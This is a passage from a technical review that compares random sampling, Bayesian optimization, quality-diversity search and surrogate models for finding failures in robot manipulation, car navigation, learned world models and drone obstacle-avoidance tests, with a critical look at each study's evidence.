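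Their pick-and-place task shows how contact can make the margin hard for a GP to model. The only parameter was the mass of a cube, from 20 to 70 g. The margin was flat up to about 35 g, then jumped repeatedly as the cube slipped out of the gripper at different points along its path. From 60 g it was flat again, because the arm couldn't lift the cube. The GP's kernel assumed that the margin varies equally quickly everywhere, so a single length scale had to fit both the flat parts and the jumps. The GP-guided tests did only about as well as evenly spaced ones. A falsifier would hardly need the GP for this task, since cubes too heavy to lift fill a fifth of the range and random sampling would find one within five tests on average. Jumps are a bigger problem when only a narrow band of masses causes a failure, because the margins at nearby masses are then of little use in predicting it.

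### Failures across different kinds of user

Random sampling does worse when a tester wants failures of many specified kinds. The earliest manipulation studies of this problem tested robots that work with people. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot predicts which of two bottles the person wants and helps to reach it. The nine parameters they varied were the bottles' coordinates and five sideways deviations in the person's path.

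The worst scenario is easy to find and not very interesting, since the robot will fail if the person always steers the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how much user error the robot tolerates at each distance between the bottles. They used *MAP-Elites*, an evolutionary search that divides user error and bottle distance into a grid and stores the worst scenario found in each cell. It creates new scenarios by making small random changes to stored ones. MAP-Elites beat uniform random sampling and CMA-ES at filling the grid with bad scenarios. In one surprising failure, the robot never reached the right bottle when one stood behind the other, even with a nearly perfect user.

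Random sampling fills the grid poorly because sampling the parameters uniformly doesn't spread the measures uniformly. Each of the five deviations lies between −5 and 5 cm, and the user's total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This error can range from 0 to 11.2 cm and averages about 6.3 cm across random draws. Errors below 2 cm, which represent a nearly perfect user, make up 18 percent of the range but only 0.17 percent of random draws, or about 17 in 10,000 simulations.

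A random sampler could avoid this by first drawing the total error uniformly and then drawing a path with that total. This works only for measures the tester can calculate before the simulation, so it wouldn't work for the robot's path length or waiting time.

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) added surrogate neural networks that predict where the person and the robot will move, and from that the completion time and the two grid measures. As in SAMOTA, an evolutionary search runs on these predictions, and the simulator tests only the scenarios the search selects. Another version uses gradients through the networks to speed up the search.

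They repeated the joystick task and added one in which a person labels three packages while the robot stamps them. The packages' positions give six parameters. The table shows the *QD-score* after 10,000 simulations. This score is the sum, over all grid cells, of the longest completion time found in each cell.

| Method | Joystick | Packages, grid A | Packages, grid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
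| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate with evolutionary search | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

Q-DEG builds on the CMA-MAE search. Grid A uses the distance between packages and the robot's confidence in a wrong guess about the person's goal. Grid B uses the robot's path length and the total waiting time.

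The better surrogate version scored 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4 times as high as random sampling. Its lead over the best search without a surrogate, which is a fairer measure of what the surrogate adds, was 19, 29 and 4 percent. On grid B, the surrogates' lead over MAP-Elites was not statistically significant. Bhatt and colleagues explain that small changes to the packages' positions easily produce varied path lengths, so MAP-Elites already does well there. The packages task is the same in both columns, but changing the two measures moved MAP-Elites from well behind CMA-MAE to ahead of it.

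A high QD-score can come from filling more cells or from finding slower scenarios, and it doesn't measure how soon the first failure appeared. It does reflect one practical difference on the joystick task, where the surrogate methods, unlike MAP-Elites, found failures with a nearly perfect user and bottles far apart.

The surrogates needed extra computing time for training and prediction. Bhatt and colleagues report that they still saved time overall on the packages task, where one simulation takes a couple of minutes. The joystick simulations last at most ten simulated seconds, which leaves much less time to save.

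### Changing the object or adding a hazard

A scenario can also change the object's shape. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small deformations that make a policy fail. The parameters are the displacements of a few chosen points on the object's surface, and the rest of the surface deforms smoothly with them.

One study tested Contact-GraspNet, a neural network that predicts where to grasp, on 22 household objects. It compared unguided Gaussian perturbations with a population-based search that keeps the most damaging shapes and randomly changes some of their points. It also compared two ways of choosing which points to move. The table shows the average relative drop in grasp success.

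| Points chosen by | Gaussian perturbation | Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a candidate list | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| A vision-language model | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Optimization lowered the success rate more than random perturbation did, but random perturbation achieved 85 to 93 percent of the same drop. The difference in speed was larger for the points that the vision-language model chose. Optimization needed 7.3 iterations on average to halve the success rate, while Gaussian perturbation needed ten, which was apparently the whole budget.

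Choosing the points added 7.9 percentage points to the drop when combined with optimization, compared with 1.8 without it. Moving all the candidate points gave the optimizer more freedom but produced a smaller drop, 71.4 percent. Here too, a better description of the scenario helped about as much as a better search.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether such failures occur outside the simulator. They printed two deformed USB plugs and had the policy try to insert them with a real arm. The policy succeeded in 90 percent of trials with the normal plug, and in 22.5 and 55 percent with the deformed ones.

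*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) places a hazardous object in the scene and looks for unsafe behaviour, such as the robot hitting the object or picking it up by mistake. The search uses the gripper's whole path. After each rollout, it moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or towards the nearest point where the gripper closed. If the gripper passed 6 cm to the left, the object moves left. BO with a single margin would use only the 6 cm distance and would need more rollouts to work out the direction.

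Within ten iterations, this search triggered the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9 to 95.5 percent of trials, depending on which of six VLAs was tested. Not all of this success is due to the search, because Zhang and colleagues first place the object in a region the gripper usually passes through and check that this position can cause the failure in another VLA. Their main results compare models rather than search methods. A natural baseline would place the object at random points along the gripper's usual path, with the same ten attempts.

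## Navigation policies and learned world models

Tests of navigation policies usually vary the obstacles' positions, and the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle can serve as the safety margin. Surrogates have had mixed results in these tests. On a simulated car, Bayesian optimization (BO) needed a third fewer scenarios than uniform sampling, but a guided tree search without a surrogate needed even fewer. In tests of a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions, a Gaussian process (GP) found rare errors far more often than random sampling did, but had a smaller advantage, or none, when large errors were common.

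### A car on a winding track

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, tested a neural network that steers a car along a winding track using lidar images. They placed three round obstacles on the track and searched for positions that made the car crash. Each scenario has six parameters, two coordinates per obstacle.

Eight methods ran 20 times each, and every run stopped at the first crash. The table gives the averages. The simulator calls the policy once per simulated second, so the number of calls measures how much driving each method had to simulate. The last column is the ratio of the two columns before it.

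| Method | Scenarios tested | Policy calls | Calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 182 | 11,564 | 64 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 | 52 |
| BO | 123 | 7,901 | 64 |
| Tree search, random replacement | 135 | 7,192 | 53 |
| Tree search, small shifts | 134 | 6,537 | 49 |
| Tree search, greedy | 116 | 5,503 | 48 |
| Tree search, simplified RRT | 96 | 4,703 | 49 |
| Tree search, full RRT | 89 | 4,524 | 51 |

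BO tested 68 percent as many scenarios as uniform sampling, but this is weak evidence for the surrogate because the counts vary so much between searches. An average of 182 over 20 random searches is compatible with a true mean from about 120 to 300. If BO's counts vary as much as random sampling's, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

BO also took more work to set up than uniform sampling, which only requires a way to place obstacles at random. For BO, Elimelech and colleagues supplied a score, the car's smallest distance from an obstacle or the edge of the track. Because a winding track doesn't fill a rectangle, they also had to replace each obstacle's x and y coordinates with its distance along the track and its closeness to the right-hand edge. They used the software's default kernel and acquisition function.

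Elimelech and colleagues suggest two reasons why the surrogate performed poorly. The car crashed only with particular combinations of obstacle positions, and a small shift in those positions could make the car pass an obstacle on the other side, which changed the margin abruptly. The surrogate also treated obstacles 1, 2 and 3 as different, although swapping two of them leaves the scene unchanged. Three obstacles can be numbered in six ways, so each simulation result applied to six points in the GP's input space, but the GP received only one of them. Numbering the obstacles in the order the car meets them would be an easy fix.

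### Reusing the start of a simulation

The tree search keeps every scenario it has tested. At each step it picks one, changes some of the obstacles and simulates the result. The car drives exactly as before until its lidar first detects a change, so the falsifier can restart the old simulation from that point. If a run takes 64 policy calls and a moved obstacle comes into view at call 40, the new scenario needs only 24 new calls.

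In the simplest version, the search picks an earlier scenario at random and replaces some of its obstacles with uniformly drawn ones, without using the safety margin. It tested more scenarios than Bayesian optimization but made 9 percent fewer policy calls. Elimelech and colleagues attribute the smaller number of calls to reusing partial simulations.

That overstates the effect of reuse. Compared with uniform sampling, reuse cut the calls per scenario by only 16 percent, or 23 percent when the obstacles moved by small shifts. The rest of the reduction came from testing 135 scenarios instead of 182. This was probably luck, because each scenario in this version, taken on its own, is still a uniform random draw, so the search shouldn't need fewer scenarios to find a crash. With 182 scenarios it would have made about 9,700 calls, more than BO. The genetic algorithm also averaged 52 calls per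 scenario, although the paper describes reuse only for the tree search, so something else may have shortened the runs too.

Reuse saves little here because changes tend to appear early. If one obstacle moves to a random new place, the earlier of its old and new positions is, on average, a third of the way along the track. Many steps move two or three obstacles at once, which tends to make the first change even earlier.

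Of the three guided versions, the greedy one always extends the scenario in which the car came closest to a collision. The other two borrow from the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a method for planning robot movements. They extend the most dangerous scenario 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, they draw a random scenario and extend the tested scenario most similar to it, which keeps the search from getting stuck. To judge similarity, the simplified RRT version compares only obstacle positions, while the full version also compares the car's paths.

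The simplified RRT used the same safety margin as BO but no surrogate, and it made 59 percent fewer policy calls than uniform sampling. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Line search also did well without a surrogate in the optimizer experiments.

BO could also reuse the early part of an old simulation when its next scenario differs only late in the route. The simulator must be able to restore a saved state, and the robot must not have seen the change before that state. In a tabletop test like the bowl study, the camera's first image usually shows every object, so there would be nothing to reuse.

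### Searching for errors in a world model

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. A planner can use it to compare several action sequences without moving the robot, and then carry out the one with the best predicted result. The world model doesn't choose actions, so it isn't a policy. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for scenarios in which a world model's predictions are far from what the simulator then produces.

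The main test uses PushT, a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. The six parameters are the coordinates of the agent, the block and the goal. Each can take five values, which gives 12,016 scenarios after excluding layouts where objects start too close together. Testing a scenario takes eight rollouts with different random seeds, and its score is the average of the four largest prediction errors, so the search looks for high scores.

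They compared random search, a GP with an upper confidence bound, and their own method, BasinLens, which adds a local search to the GP. The local search takes the four worst scenarios so far and changes one coordinate at a time to any other allowed value, for example by moving the goal sideways. BasinLens then ranks these candidates together with the GP's top 16. They ran each method 64 times. Each run tested 64 scenarios, the first three chosen at random.

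| | Random | GP | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a score of 1.60 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Scenarios tested per success at 1.60 | 552 | 126 | 90 |
| Runs that reached a score of 1.55 | 35.9% | 62.5% | 71.9% |

The middle row is calculated from their results and includes the unsuccessful runs. By this measure, the GP was more than four times as efficient as random search. The difference in successes, 26 to 7, is too large to plausibly be chance. BasinLens's lead over the GP is less certain (p = 0.06). At the easier threshold of 1.55, the GP succeeded 1.7 times as often as random search, down from 3.7 times at 1.60.

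A GP can help only if scenarios close to bad ones also tend to be bad, and Shi and colleagues measured this. On a separate grid, they took eight of the worst scenarios, moved one coordinate at a time by one step, and simulated these neighbourhoods with new seeds. The average score was 1.25 around the worst scenarios, compared with 0.61 around middling ones and 0.55 around random ones.

They also retested some of the selected scenarios, which matters because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep scores that were high by chance. On a smaller grid of 576 scenarios, the scenarios selected by BasinLens, random search and the GP averaged 1.31, 1.29 and 1.28 on new seeds, compared with 1.19 for the default scenario. The choice of method made little difference to how bad the selected scenarios really were on that grid.

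Large prediction errors are also an imperfect guide to robot failures. Shi and colleagues compared a planner that ranked action sequences by the world model's predictions with one that ranked them by simulated outcomes. In the four scenarios with the largest errors, the first planner left the block about 10 percent farther from the goal than it started. It made slight progress in middling and random scenarios. Switching to simulated outcomes improved progress by 0.44 in the worst scenarios, 0.47 in the middling ones and 0.33 in the random ones, where 1 means closing the whole distance. Bad predictions therefore reduced the planner's progress about as much in middling scenarios as in the worst ones, so a tester who wants to find policy failures should search for them directly.

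### Where random search kept up

The same paper includes several smaller tests with other world models, tasks and sets of scenarios. The table shows how often each method found a scenario among the worst 5 or 10 percent. The last column gives the results for BasinLens on PushT and for a related local search on PointMaze, a maze navigation task.

| World model and task | Scenarios | Tested per run | Target | Random | GP or similar rule | With local search |
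|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, PushT | 431 | 16 | Worst 5% | 56.2% | 68.9% | 67.2% |
| LeWM, PushT | 431 | 32 | Worst 5% | 82.8% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 512 | 32 | Worst 5% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| JEPA-WM, PointMaze | 480 | 16 | Worst 10% | 78.1% | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| JEPA-WM, PointMaze | 480 | 32 | Worst 10% | 96.1% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

On the grid of 431 scenarios, the GP led random search after 16 tests by too much to be chance. After 32 tests, random search was the best of the standard methods, though its lead over the GP was small enough to be chance. The GP seems to have got stuck, since 36 percent of its runs that hadn't reached the target after 16 tests did so in the next 16, compared with 61 percent for random search. A falsifier that switched to random scenarios halfway might have done better than either method.

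Another surrogate, a linear regression that included products of pairs of parameters, did much better on this grid and reached the target in 96.1 percent of runs. The errors probably depended on combinations of positions that the GP was slow to learn.

On PointMaze, the problem may lie in how the testers described the scenarios. One parameter was the simulator's reset seed, a number from 0 to 11 that determines the starting situation. Seeds have no natural order, but the surrogate treated them as positions on a line, spaced so closely that even seeds 0 and 11 had a correlation of 0.95. As a result, it barely distinguished between starting situations. The local search compared only scenarios with the same seed. After 16 tests, it had found larger errors on average than random search, while the surrogate alone had found smaller ones.

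Four more tests used action sequences in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A surrogate rule had the highest average in three and random search in one, while BasinLens-style search led in none. The rule was simpler than a fitted GP. It averaged past errors, giving more weight to those from similar scenarios. These tests are weak evidence about surrogates, because each run covered only 6 or 16 scenarios, with four or eight repeats. In one of the three wins, the lead was less than 0.01 percent.

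The GP's clearest success came where neighbouring scenarios had similar errors and random search needed about 550 scenarios to find one that met the target. When one scenario in 20 met the target, random search already had little room to improve after 32 tests. But the GP also did well on DINO-WM with a target of the worst 5 percent, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues suggest that their local search helps most when the parameters have different meanings and interact. They warn that the model, the task and the kind of prediction all change together across these tests, so the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

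### Drones and obstacles

Simulations that take less compute can help random methods as well as multi-fidelity BO. In the yearly drone-testing competition, a simplified simulator helped a mostly random method win.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh et al., 2024) describes the first edition. The tools place up to four boxes near the route of a simulated drone. The drone uses PX4-Avoidance, conventional software that steers it around obstacles seen by its cameras. A test exposes a failure if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a box. Each tool had 200 simulations on each of six routes.

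The baseline was Surrealist, a greedy search, so we can't tell from the results whether any tool beat random sampling. Surrealist came sixth of seven with a score of 9.7. WOGAN-UAV, which uses the same kind of generative network as the WOGAN tool in the lane-keeping track, won with 53.7, just ahead of a tree search called TUMB with 52.0. AmbieGen, an evolutionary search that used planned path lengths as a quick-to-compute surrogate for difficulty, came fifth with 18.5. The scoring makes the search methods hard to compare because it divides by the square of the number of boxes, so the same near miss in the same flight time scores four times as much with two boxes as with four.

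The 2025 winner, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), draws its scenarios at random, but from a very small space. It places one thin wall across the route and a second at right angles to it, which forces the drone into an S-shaped path. The generator picks the first wall's size, angle and position at random, and fixed rules based on how the drone plans its path determine most of the rest.

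Their tool then predicts each flight with a simplified simulator, which runs the drone's real path planner but replaces the flight physics with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 m/s. It is about ten times as fast as the full simulator, which the tool runs only for flights that look dangerous. The simplified simulator serves as a surrogate but needs no training set. The tool won both 2025 competitions. In ICST's *Tool Competition* (2025), it finished ahead of an entrant that combined reinforcement learning with an upper-confidence-bound rule.

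Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used a neural network for the screening instead. They trained it on 2,716 simulations of one straight route to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. To avoid retraining the network for a new route, they chose one segment of that route, then rotated and shifted it to line up with the training route. The network screens large batches of random scenarios, and the full simulator runs only the selected ones. Unlike BO, this method doesn't refit its surrogate between simulations, so the selected tests could all run in parallel.

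The drone came too close in 375 of 900 selected tests, or 42 percent, compared with 265 of the 2,716 training simulations, or 10 percent. The two figures come from different routes, so the comparison is rough. The rate across both sets is 18 percent. The training scenarios came from a generator that already used knowledge of what makes flights difficult. Shrinah and colleagues expect that purely random sampling would have found far fewer failures, but they didn't test this.

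They also compared their method with the 2025 winner on three routes, giving each tool 100 simulations per route. The new tool, which uses a neural network, submitted 146 tests, and the earlier one submitted 114. When the tests were repeated three times and the distances averaged, the drone still came too close in 58 of the 60 scored tests from the new tool, but in only 24 of 57 from the earlier one.

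The network did this despite poor predictions on some routes. Its typical error was 0.5 m on held-out scenarios from the training route and 0.7 m on a route that crosses the obstacle area once. On routes that cross it two or three times, the error rose to about 1.4 m, nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold, because the training data had no examples of a drone coming back past the same obstacles. On those routes, 34 and 42 percent of the selected tests still exposed a failure. A surrogate can be useful for screening even if its predicted distances are wrong, as long as it ranks dangerous scenarios near the top.
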